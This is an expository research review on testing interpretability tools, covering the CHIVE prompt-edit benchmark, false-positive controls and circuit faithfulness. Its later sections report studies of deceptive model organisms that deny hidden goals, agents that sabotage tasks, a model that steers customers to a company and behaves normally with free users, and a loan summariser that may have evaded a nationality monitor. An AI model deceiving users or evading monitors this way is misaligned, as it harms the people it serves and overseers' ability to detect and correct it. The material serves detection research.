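In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition, it had no other information. In the other conditions, it could call one interpretability tool up to five times. With the activation oracle, it chose a stretch of the conversation and asked a question about the activations there. With the NLA or the SAE, it chose up to 32 tokens per call. The NLA returned a description of the activation at each token, and the SAE returned the labels of the 15 most active features.

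Claude models had found the behaviours and chosen the claims, so a Claude predictor might have had an unfair advantage from the text alone. The researchers therefore repeated the Gemma test with two other companies' models as predictors. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

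| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini considerably worse. The tools gave no uplift on Qwen3-8B either.

Karvonen and colleagues tried several ways to overturn this result, but none produced uplift. They allowed Opus between 2 and 10 calls and between 16 and 64 tokens per call, but its score stayed within 0.012 of the baseline, and every confidence interval included zero. For short conversations, they supplied the NLA's description of every token, in case the agent had been choosing the wrong ones. They also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool.

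The tools also did not help when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering. The baseline predictor scored higher in this setting, at 0.87, perhaps because it could read the reasoning. It scored only 0.78 on the claims it was unsure about, which left more room for improvement, but the tools did not help there either.

### What the tool outputs contained

A true claim links a feature of the prompt to a behaviour. The tools' outputs usually mentioned the feature and the behaviour, which were normally visible in the conversation already, but rarely connected them. A language model read the NLA descriptions that the predictor had requested for 479 true claims about Gemma, looking for an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. It found such a statement for three claims (0.6 per cent). When it searched the descriptions of every token, the figure rose only to 1.2 per cent.

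This is not very surprising, because an NLA's training rewards reconstructing the activation, not predicting what would happen if the prompt were different.

Weaker hints were more common. At least one description supported the proposed link for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. The hints alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the conversation on the same claims. Adding the hints to the conversation raised the score by 0.001, so they seem to have repeated what the predictor could already work out.

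The tools did change the predictor's answers. With the NLA, the predictor changed its yes-or-no answer on 16 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, and more than four-fifths of these changes were towards "the edit will have no effect". Accuracy on true claims therefore fell from 73 to 63 per cent, while accuracy on false claims rose from 74 to 81 per cent. AUROC largely fails to reflect such a shift because it depends only on the order of the estimates, which stays the same if they all fall equally. An engineer using the NLA to choose which edits to try would have missed more of the ones that work.

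Karvonen and colleagues report that, for the misread function, an NLA description of Gemma as probably generating an integer "between min and max" helped the predictor recognise that the names had caused the error. In another case, a user pasted in code recovered from a compiled program, and Gemma wrongly explained one piece of notation as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The baseline predictor thought the explanation depended on the surrounding code. The NLA descriptions were all about preventing optimisation and did not mention recovered code, so the predictor correctly switched to expecting the same mistake from the notation alone.

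In one case, the NLA made the prediction worse. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default value for an unrelated tool, and replacing that default stopped the behaviour. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers. The predictor had been right without the NLA, but with these descriptions it concluded that the default was irrelevant and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32.

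These examples come from earlier runs, so we can't tell from them which kind of case is more common. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about the results, a reader asked whether the tools had failed more by suggesting wrong causes or by missing the right ones. The reader suggested that if they had mostly missed the right ones, it might be because many of the behaviours were simple correlations learned from training data, with little processing for a tool to detect. For example, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers when the show came first in the list, but in only 4 when it came last. In its written reasoning, the model gave the show's fame as the reason. The reader guessed that lists of shows in the training data usually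 begin with the best one. If so, a tool could still detect the weight the model gave to the first position, but the origin of the habit would be in the training data rather than the activations.

### How far the null result reaches

The test excludes every tool that intervenes on the model, because intervening would come close to running the experiment itself. This is reasonable, but it rules out ablation, activation patching and steering, which supply most of the causal evidence about how the network handles loops and brackets. The null result therefore applies only to tools that read the model without intervening on it.

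Nobody knows the best achievable score either. Some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them, so a baseline of 0.81 might be close to the maximum or far below it. Researchers could find out more by giving the predictor the results of the other experiments from the same investigation. For example, the results for "upper" and "lower" would make the effect of "a" and "b" easier to predict. If the score rose well above 0.81, that would show that the baseline had left room for a tool to improve on it.

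Some claims also seem to need little insight into the model. *Sample binary causal claims*, a set of 20 examples in an earlier format, includes a case in which a user's code defines a database field named "relatedReviews". In 22 of 30 answers, the model wrote "related_reviews" instead, which would make the code fail. When the agent renamed the field "xyzFooBar", "related_reviews" appeared in none of 30 answers. The agent was testing whether the model would leave a meaningless name unchanged, and it did. But the yes-or-no question is only about "related_reviews", and a predictor could guess that this name would disappear once the original was gone. Claims like this raise the baseline, so tools have less room to improve on it.

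All the causes are features of the prompt, so a tool that identified the neurons through which "max" and "min" mislead Gemma would get no credit unless this improved its predictions. The answers also stopped at 500 tokens, which is too short for the long loops of reasoning models, so CHIVE provides little direct evidence about looping.

It is also unclear whether better tools of the same kind would do better. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied a simpler counterfactual question by giving Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions in a row. A black square marked the right option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. In 438 cases, the model picked the marked option but answered correctly when the mark was absent, so the mark had misled it. In another 438, it gave the same wrong answer with or without the mark. A judge then had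 to use a natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) description of the activation at the last square to try to tell the two kinds of case apart.

The researchers improved the NLA by letting it read many layers and earlier positions, and by briefly rewarding accurate statements. Most of their other scores rose, but the score for predicting the effects of prompt edits did not. It had also stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about counterfactuals, and that the NLA already reports the information that is there.

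This is plausible, because the activations record one run of the model and the question is about a different run. But the evidence is indirect. The information could be present without helping to rebuild the activation, in which case training would not reward an NLA for reporting it. A more direct test would be to train a probe on the activations to separate the two groups of 438. If the probe did much better than the NLA, the information would be present and the NLA would be failing to report it.

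### Training models to predict themselves

CHIVE also produces training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when shown one of their own conversations and a claim about it. They used about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The larger model had investigated its own behaviour, so it was not just learning from a stronger investigator.

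Both models became much better at predicting the effects of edits in conversations they had not seen. They scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without special training. On the unfiltered claims, they did slightly better than Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033, mainly where the mechanism was vague.

The training also carried over to a different task. After the user gave an opinion, the models judged whether people who described a dispute online had behaved badly, then predicted whether their verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted a change. Afterwards, it predicted one in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had affected its verdict and 9 per cent of those where it had not. The larger model still rarely predicted a change, doing so in only 11 per cent of the cases where the opinion had affected its verdict.

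Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

A model that predicts itself well may have privileged access, meaning information about its own internal state that an outsider lacks, or it may have learned its habits from the training examples, as any other model could. To separate these possibilities, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples of Qwen's behaviour, then trained both on examples of Llama's. If the models had privileged access, each should have predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, but neither did.

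*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar result without this training. When models predicted their own behaviour from a record of their past behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records reached 0.28. The useful information was in the records, and the models had no advantage in using it to predict themselves.

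The wider evidence is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues note that Li, Guo and colleagues did find an advantage for self-prediction with planted hints, using the same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues can't explain the difference. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over whether such an advantage comes from privileged access or from similarity, since models predict similar models best and each model is most similar to itself.

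### An observer trained on the same kind of data

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) reuses the CHIVE pipeline and reaches a different conclusion about privileged access. The study adds an observer role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer has the same weights as the assistant that talks to users, and it answers questions about the assistant's behaviour. On five tasks, such as detecting flattery, lies and cheating on programming tests, its average AUROC was 0.907. Two larger models from other families, trained on the same data, reached only 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this gap as evidence of privileged access.

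A weakness of the comparison is that the training may have suited the two trained outsiders badly. They did much worse than GLM-5.3, another outside model, which scored 0.828 by reading the conversations with no special training. Karvonen and colleagues' design is better balanced because each of their models served as both insider and outsider, although they used smaller models and a different task.

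The CHIVE questions played no part in this comparison, since the researchers used them only in a later stage that taught the observer to reason before answering. That stage included 4,520 questions about how often the assistant would show a behaviour after an edit. The reward was

1 − (p − y)²,

where p is the observer's prediction and y is the measured rate, slightly adjusted for the small number of samples. If the true rate is 0.2, a prediction of 0.3 earns 0.99 and a prediction of 0.9 earns 0.51. Together with a set of multiple-choice questions, this training raised the observer's score when it reasoned from 0.719 to 0.823. It still did better when it answered immediately, and the study does not separate the effects of the two kinds of question.

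The study also tested an activation oracle, and the results fit the null result from CHIVE. The oracle correctly predicted ordinary features of the assistant's next answer, such as its opening words or format, 71 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for the observer and 48 per cent for GLM-5.3. On deciding whether the assistant would have reached a different verdict without the user's opinion, the oracle scored 0.638 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.697. The oracle's training had included predicting answers, which gave it an advantage on the first task. Even so, the activations clearly held useful information about what the model was going to write, and the oracle was much less successful at using them to predict what the model would have written after a different prompt.

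## False positives: explanations where there is nothing to find

A test that contains only real causes cannot expose a tool that always finds something. Suppose a tool attributes every cut-off answer to the network. It may be right about models that have lost their stop token, but it will be wrong about answers that only ran into a length limit. Without any of these length-limit cases, a benchmark would record only the tool's successes. Researchers therefore also need null cases, in which they know that no cause of the kind the tool reports exists. They still need real causes, because a tool that never reported anything would pass every null case.

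### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found small regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested each region separately and did not correct for the number of tests. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 of them.

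*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same problem in neural networks. The researchers randomized the weights of BERT, an older language model, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and a probe could partly predict the review's sentiment, although the network had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of tests removes such correlations. The probe's result is harder to remove because a word like "awful" carries sentiment before any layer processes it, and random layers pass on some of that information.

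Other tools, including methods that search for circuits, also produce plausible results on random networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports this for SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. They fixed random values for either its feature directions or the patterns that activate its features, and trained only the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. In one version, training could still turn the directions by up to about 37 degrees, so that version was not wholly random. Even so, a sensible label on a feature that is active during a loop is weak evidence that the model uses that feature.

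The descriptions that language models write for SAE features can themselves be false positives. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for checking these descriptions. One of its categories is for features that respond to texts with no common pattern, and the language models had written descriptions for these features too.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counted an NLA's false positives using a set of fine-tuned models, each associated with a particular word. It checked how often the descriptions of each model mentioned the other models' words. Most words rarely appeared in the wrong descriptions, but for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40 per cent of the descriptions of models that had a different word, so a mention of books in the description of the "book" model was weak evidence that the model was associated with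 that word.

A natural language autoencoder's training does little to discourage false claims in its descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) replaced a true description with an equally fluent one containing a false claim, and the error in the rebuilt activation grew by only 0.06 degrees. Substituting a description of a different activation increased the error by 23.86 degrees.

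### Comparing a finding with null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes testing each finding against null models, which keep the network's architecture but destroy the computation that the finding is about. A researcher applies the same tool to the real network and to B null models, scores every explanation in the same way, and calculates

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1).

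The score might be a probe's accuracy or the correlation between attribution scores and measured ablation effects. The added 1s count the real network as a member of the group. If its explanation were no better than the others, every rank would be equally likely, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1).

The researchers tried this on probes, with 100 null models for each task. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat those on the randomised copies. The test does not reject everything, since the last layers of Pythia-160M represented the locations of places better than null models that kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them.

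A layer that fails this test may still contain the information. Failing it shows only that the trained layers add little to what the words already supply. Other null models are used to test different things. Shuffling the labels, for example, tests whether the activations are related to them at all.

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found that a test based on shuffled labels can let false positives through. They looked for attention heads whose output differed between cases where a model abandoned a correct answer because a user objected and cases where it kept the answer. They set a threshold for each head by shuffling the labels for these two outcomes among replies to the same question. At the first layer, the model has barely begun to process the text, so the heads there cannot represent whether it is about to give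 in. Yet 57 per cent of them passed in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 25 per cent in the middle layers. The prompts worded the user's doubt in different ways, and the heads were probably responding to the wording. A study that compares looping text with normal text has the same weakness, because the two differ in many ways besides the cause of the loop.

A direction in a model's activations may also correlate with a behaviour without helping to cause it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Aamir and Bin Adil found a direction that predicted giving in better than a shuffled-label baseline. Removing it changed the rate of giving in by −2.1 percentage points, with an interval that included zero (−5.9 to +2.1). In the 7-billion-parameter model, where the direction predicted the behaviour much better, removing it lowered the rate from 17.8 to 13.0 per cent.

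### What five random controls can show

The formula also applies to random edits. Lazaridis and colleagues compared each of their Gemma 4 edits with five random ones, so even an edit that beat all five gets

p = (1 + 0) / (5 + 1) = 1/6,

or about 0.17. No result could have given a lower value. It takes at least 19 controls to reach 0.05.

Five controls are better at exposing a weak claim. If two of the random edits work as well as the chosen one, p is 3/6, and we have little reason to think the chosen components are special. Lazaridis and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on another model, LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking. Their edit reduced loops from four in nine runs to one, but one of the five random edits did equally well, so p is 2/6. They did not treat this as evidence that their chosen neurons were specific to loops.

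Combining the four Gemma models adds little. With reasoning on, the chosen edit beat all five random ones in two of the models. With reasoning off, it also did so in two, though not the same two. If each model had a one-in-six chance of this, the probability of at least two successes in four would be

1 − (5/6)⁴ − 4 × (1/6) × (5/6)³ = 171/1,296,

or about 13 per cent, not much lower than the 17 per cent for a single edit. We cannot simply pool the results from the two modes, because they come from the same edits and prompts.

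An edit that fails to beat its controls does not prove that the components are irrelevant, because a stronger edit, or one elsewhere in the network, might have had an effect. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes standards of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves, treats such a result as showing only that the claim is "not established".

### Three causes among a thousand components

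Even a tool with a low false-positive rate can be wrong most of the time if real causes are rare. Suppose a network has 1,000 components, three of which cause a loop. A tool detects 90 per cent of real causes and wrongly reports 5 per cent of the other components. On average, it reports

- 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 real causes, and
- 0.05 × 997 ≈ 50 false ones.

The tool's precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 2.7/52.6, or about 5 per cent. For half of its reports to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.27 per cent.

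One remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 0.05 by the number of components gives 0.00005, but by the permutation formula, reaching that value takes at least 19,999 null models. Another method needs fewer null models. It records only the highest component score in each null model and compares the real scores with these maxima. Nineteen null models are then enough to reach 0.05, however many components there are. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used this method to look for the SAE feature whose activation differed most between two sets of texts. The largest difference was 31.55. Across 200 shuffles of the labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, which gives p = 1/201.

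Another remedy is to treat the tool's reports as candidates and test each one by ablation. If the ablation test has the same error rates as the tool and its mistakes are independent of the tool's, it will leave about 2.4 real causes and 2.5 false ones, so precision rises to about half. Lazaridis and colleagues used attribution this way, so a false positive took some computing time to test but did not end up as a false explanation.

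Stricter tests can remove many apparent findings. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) reports tests of 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data. About 40 looked at least somewhat positive, roughly 27 of these survived a first comparison with a null, and fewer than 15 survived the strictest one.

### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

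A circuit that explains a behaviour should pass the sufficiency test, in which researchers keep the circuit and replace the signals from the rest of the network. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that this test can favour the wrong circuit.

The replacement also changes the circuit's own inputs. An attention head in the circuit normally receives signals from many earlier components, some of them outside the circuit. During the test, the researcher replaces the outside signals with signals from a different prompt, an average, or zero. The head then receives inputs it would not normally receive, which Geng and colleagues call context distortion. A circuit may score well because it still works on these inputs, even if it is a poor account of what the model normally does.

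Their main faithfulness score is

F = −(average KL divergence between the whole model's output probabilities and the circuit's),

where KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. They compared this score with the circuit's behaviour on new prompts, which they usually measured by how often it gave the same answer as the whole model. They tested pairs of circuits of equal size that the same discovery method had produced, on four tasks in pretrained language models. The table shows how often the score preferred the circuit with the worse behaviour, and how much worse it was on average in those pairs.

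| Discovery method | Signals from other prompts | Average loss | Signals set to zero | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% of pairs | 2.0 points | 42.9% of pairs | 11.8 points |
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge attribution patching with averaged gradients | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |

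When the replacement signals came from other prompts, as is standard, the mistakes were common but usually minor. Geng and colleagues tested each circuit on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals, so a one-point difference is often about three answers in 300, and some of the reversals may be noise. The results for zeros are more worrying because zeroing components is a common way to study loops. The measure of behaviour is also imperfect, because they had to replace the outside signals with ones from other prompts to obtain it.

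To test whether context distortion was responsible, the researchers took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits, trying up to 50 random selections of signals for each pair. In 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of signals was enough. This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the mistakes. It would be stronger if the same search rarely overturned rankings that were already correct, since otherwise the rankings might simply be easy to reverse.

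### Several circuits for one behaviour

A tool can also look wrong because the question has more than one good answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. If we set B to zero, the output still equals X, so A alone passes the usual test. B alone also passes, as do both together.

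We can also test these answers by forcing A to 1 when X is 0. The output becomes 1, but someone who thought B was the whole circuit would have predicted 0. Only the answer that includes both A and B predicts every such result. A benchmark that listed A as the only cause would wrongly count B as a false positive.

In larger networks, the result can depend on details that researchers seldom report. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in an ordinary model with those in a version that had 75 per cent of its weights fixed at zero. The number of heads on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, averaged 0.666. That is about what two lists sharing eight heads would give, so the models seemed to share much of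 their circuit.

However, many heads had equal scores, and the software had broken ties by taking heads in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, using the same models and scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a head in common. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, close to the random baseline of 0.155.

Other claims held up better. Different ways of extracting a circuit mostly agreed on which training conditions produced larger circuits. In the sparse model, Sheng and Fu removed the components that appeared in the circuits for multi-rule proofs but not in those for the matching single-rule proofs. Accuracy on multi-rule proofs fell from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed above 99 per cent. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report their extraction method,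 tie-breaking rule and random baseline. The same information would be useful in any study that compares the neurons behind two loops.

### Null cases from benign failures

Random networks are convenient null models, but they don't produce fluent text. Benign failures can supply null cases in working language models, where an interpretability tool has to handle both fluent text and meaningful activations.

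| Null case | Correct report | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Run of the same prompt without the failure | No loop is developing | Normal runs have tested a loop alarm; a test of explanations is a proposal |
| Complete answer cut short by a token limit | Nothing in the network ended the text | Proposal |
| Fault in the serving software | The weights are not the cause | Proposal |

Duan and colleagues counted false alarms in normal runs, which shows how well a tool warns of loops, but its explanations need a separate test. A researcher could give the tool pairs of runs from the same prompt, one looping and one normal, each stopped before any text repeats, and count how often it reports the cause of a loop in the normal run. Reporting only that a loop-promoting neuron is active would not be a mistake, because the neuron may be active in both runs and outweighed by other components in the normal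 one. CHIVE also contains something like null cases, which are false claims about prompt edits that made no difference. NLA descriptions sometimes supported these claims.

Cut-off answers would give the cleanest test. Researchers could let a model finish an answer, cut the text at token 400, and give the tool the shortened version with its activations. A token limit has no effect until the software reaches it, so as long as the prompt does not mention the limit, these activations are the same as in the complete run. They cannot contain a cause of the cut, so any internal cause the tool reports is a false positive. For tools that answer in prose, the test should also include a neutrally worded question, because "Why did the model stop here?" implies that the model stopped. No one is known to have scored a tool this way.

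The same is true of serving faults. The bugs that Anthropic described affected private systems, but Aamir and Bin Adil found one while running a model that anyone can download. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B in TransformerLens, a library that lets researchers read and alter activations, 13 per cent of its replies fell into loops. Under 1 per cent did when the same weights ran in an ordinary inference program, although both programs always picked the most probable token. Qwen2.5-7B did not have this problem. Aamir and Bin Adil did not trace the bug.

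This result matters beyond benchmarks because researchers use such libraries to study loops. Someone who collected loops from Llama in this way and traced them to particular attention heads might be explaining a fault in their own software. As with the misplaced Thai greeting in Claude's answers, the fairest place to test a tool is just before the first token where the two runs differ. Even there, the software may have distorted the activations, so the test would be fair only for claims about the weights.

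A benchmark would need many null cases. A tool with a false-positive rate of f has probability (1 − f)ⁿ of making no mistakes on n independent cases. For a rate of 1 per cent, this probability first falls below 0.05 at n = 299, so a tool that makes no mistakes on 50 cases could still have a rate of several per cent. Cut-off answers are easy to produce and could supply thousands of cases, provided that they come from many different prompts.

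## Whether success on benign failures carries over to safety-relevant behaviour

Suppose one interpretability tool explains loops and format errors better than another. This would matter for safety if the same tool also did better on deception, hidden goals or reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Researchers could measure this by scoring a set of tools on both kinds of behaviour, ranking them each time, and calculating the rank correlation

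ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of tools and d is the difference between a tool's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether interpretability tools rank the same on benign failures as on safety-relevant behaviour. Such a test would need more tools than most studies compare, because two rankings of three tools agree completely by chance one time in six, while two rankings of five tools do so one time in 120. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how misleading a small sample can be. Scores on two safety benchmarks had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

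The tools would also have to score differently on the benign failures for their ranking to carry over to safety-relevant behaviour. In the main CHIVE test, the three tools had almost the same score, so their order is noise and could not predict their order on anything else.

### From one kind of lying to another

The closest evidence comes from lie detectors. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested the same detectors on two kinds of lying. In the first, prompts induced 31 open models to give false answers to trivia questions that they answered correctly under a neutral prompt. In the second, 13 model organisms had learned a hidden behaviour and denied it when asked. For example, one assumed the user was a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender.

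Three of the detectors do not use the model's written reasoning. The Apollo probe uses activations from throughout the answer. The Did-You-Lie probe uses the activation at the model's yes-or-no reply when asked whether it lied. The third detector uses the pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no" across 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

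| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The detector with the lowest balanced accuracy on prompted lies had the highest on trained lies. Three detectors are too few to say much about rankings, but all three clearly did worse on trained lies. Part of the Apollo probe's drop comes from its threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary answers. The probe still scored a lie above an honest answer 75 per cent of the time, but the threshold no longer separated the two.

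Cooney and colleagues then put the gender behaviour into a prompt instead of training it. Apollo and the unrelated questions still did little better than guessing, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the training had caused its earlier drop. A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage because the researchers had also used that reasoning to verify that the models held the hidden beliefs.

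In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results by training probes on more varied data. They collected 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement that contradicted something earlier in the same conversation. Anyone can check these labels by reading the text. The probes detected sabotage by software agents with an AUROC of up to 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agents' actions. The probes also detected false denials of hidden goals, with an AUROC of at least 0.90 on five of eight model organisms. Seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues.

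This is good evidence that a detector can learn from simple, checkable cases and work on more serious ones. However, reading the activations added little to the detection of hidden goals, where one of the best probes had a median AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.913 for a baseline that only compared the model's probabilities of admitting and denying the lie. The sabotaging agents were also following instructions to sabotage.

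The training and test cases also both involved false statements. To detect sabotage, the researchers asked the agent whether it had done anything the user had not requested, supplied the answer "No", and checked whether the activations indicated that this answer was false. A loop or a missing bracket involves no false statement, so these results give little reason to expect that success on such failures would carry over to safety-relevant behaviour.

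Even among false statements, a probe that detects one kind may miss another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on one of five simple kinds of true and false statements worked well on the others in Llama 3.3 70B but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) cites earlier probes that had learned shortcuts, such as relying on negation or writing style. Such a probe can do worse than guessing when the shortcut's relationship to truth is reversed in new data.

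### The argument for a checkable proxy

Karvonen and colleagues argue that some gap between test and use is unavoidable, because a test needs answers that can be checked independently and people most need interpretability tools when no such check exists. The best substitute is a proxy task with the same form as the real one, in which the tool has to help explain why a model did something odd. A tool that improves on the proxy may have become more reliable in general, while failure on simple causes is a bad sign for causes that are harder to find.

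How much a result on the easier test, benign failures, should change our minds depends on how often a tool that works on deception would also pass it. Suppose one tool in five works on deception, 90 per cent of these would pass, and half of the other tools would pass too. A pass then raises the chance that a tool works on deception from 20 to 31 per cent, while a failure lowers it to about 5 per cent. These invented numbers show how a failure can be more informative than a pass. If only half of the tools that work on deception would pass, neither result would change the 20 per cent estimate.

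Karvonen and colleagues add that a proxy is useful only to the extent that the causes prompt edits can reveal overlap with those people use the tools to find. They see some overlap in CHIVE because many of its behaviours depend on how the model interpreted its input, such as an ambiguous sentence. There is less overlap for many benign generation failures, because mismatched stop tokens or a fault in the serving software have little to do with how the model interpreted its input.

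### Why deception may be a different problem

A tool could fail on benign errors and still work on deception if deception leaves a clearer mark in the activations. In their blog post, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have better-defined representations than coding mistakes. Their paper describes a game in which investigators had to find a secret word that a model had learned to conceal. One successful strategy was to read which concepts were active at the start of the model's turn and pick out any that were absent from the conversation. That strategy would not help with the misread function, because "max" and "min" were already in the prompt. An unspoken suspicion of being tested might be more like the secret word, since the conversation may never mention testing.

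A comment below the forum version of the post, apparently by co-author Samuel Marks, raises a related objection. Marks expects interpretability to help most where behavioural experiments are hard to run. For instance, a model might refrain from killing someone only because the scenario looks like a test. Varying the scenario's realism would reveal this, but it is very hard to write a realistic scenario in which a chatbot could kill someone. CHIVE takes its answers from prompt edits, so it contains only cases where such experiments work. Marks still thought the tools could have helped in those cases, and he lowered his opinion of them when they did not.

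A tool can also explain a loop without describing the model's beliefs or goals. To explain a lie, it has to show that the model represented the truth but output something else, and perhaps what goal the lie served. A tool could be excellent at finding neurons that promote "Volans" and still be unable to do this.

Finally, a deceptive model might hide its reasoning from a tool or behave well under examination, whereas a loop does not depend on whether anyone is looking for it. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train any organism to evade their detectors, so their results may be too optimistic. Hollinsworth and colleagues report a milder version of the problem. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. With a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, their probe caught 94 per cent of the denials made to business customers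 but only 2 per cent of those made to free users. The model had learned to behave normally with free users, so in those conversations it may not have "believed" that it had the goal. The probe could be right about each conversation and still mislead an auditor who tested the model only as a free user.

### Why confident labels for deception are lacking

To rank tools by how well they detect deception, researchers need examples they know are deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody has such examples. Their paper covers strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to bring about some outcome. To label a case, researchers must know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

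One difficulty is telling a plan from a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play, because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude, and only this kind of deception counts as strategic. We could test whether the dog is being strategic by seeing whether it stops whining when its owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers would have to vary the information a language model is given about its audience in a similar way.

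Smith and colleagues consider a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. Training rewarded the summarising model for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to evade the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording without representing the reason for it. They think the habit is more likely, but the summaries alone can't show which explanation is correct.

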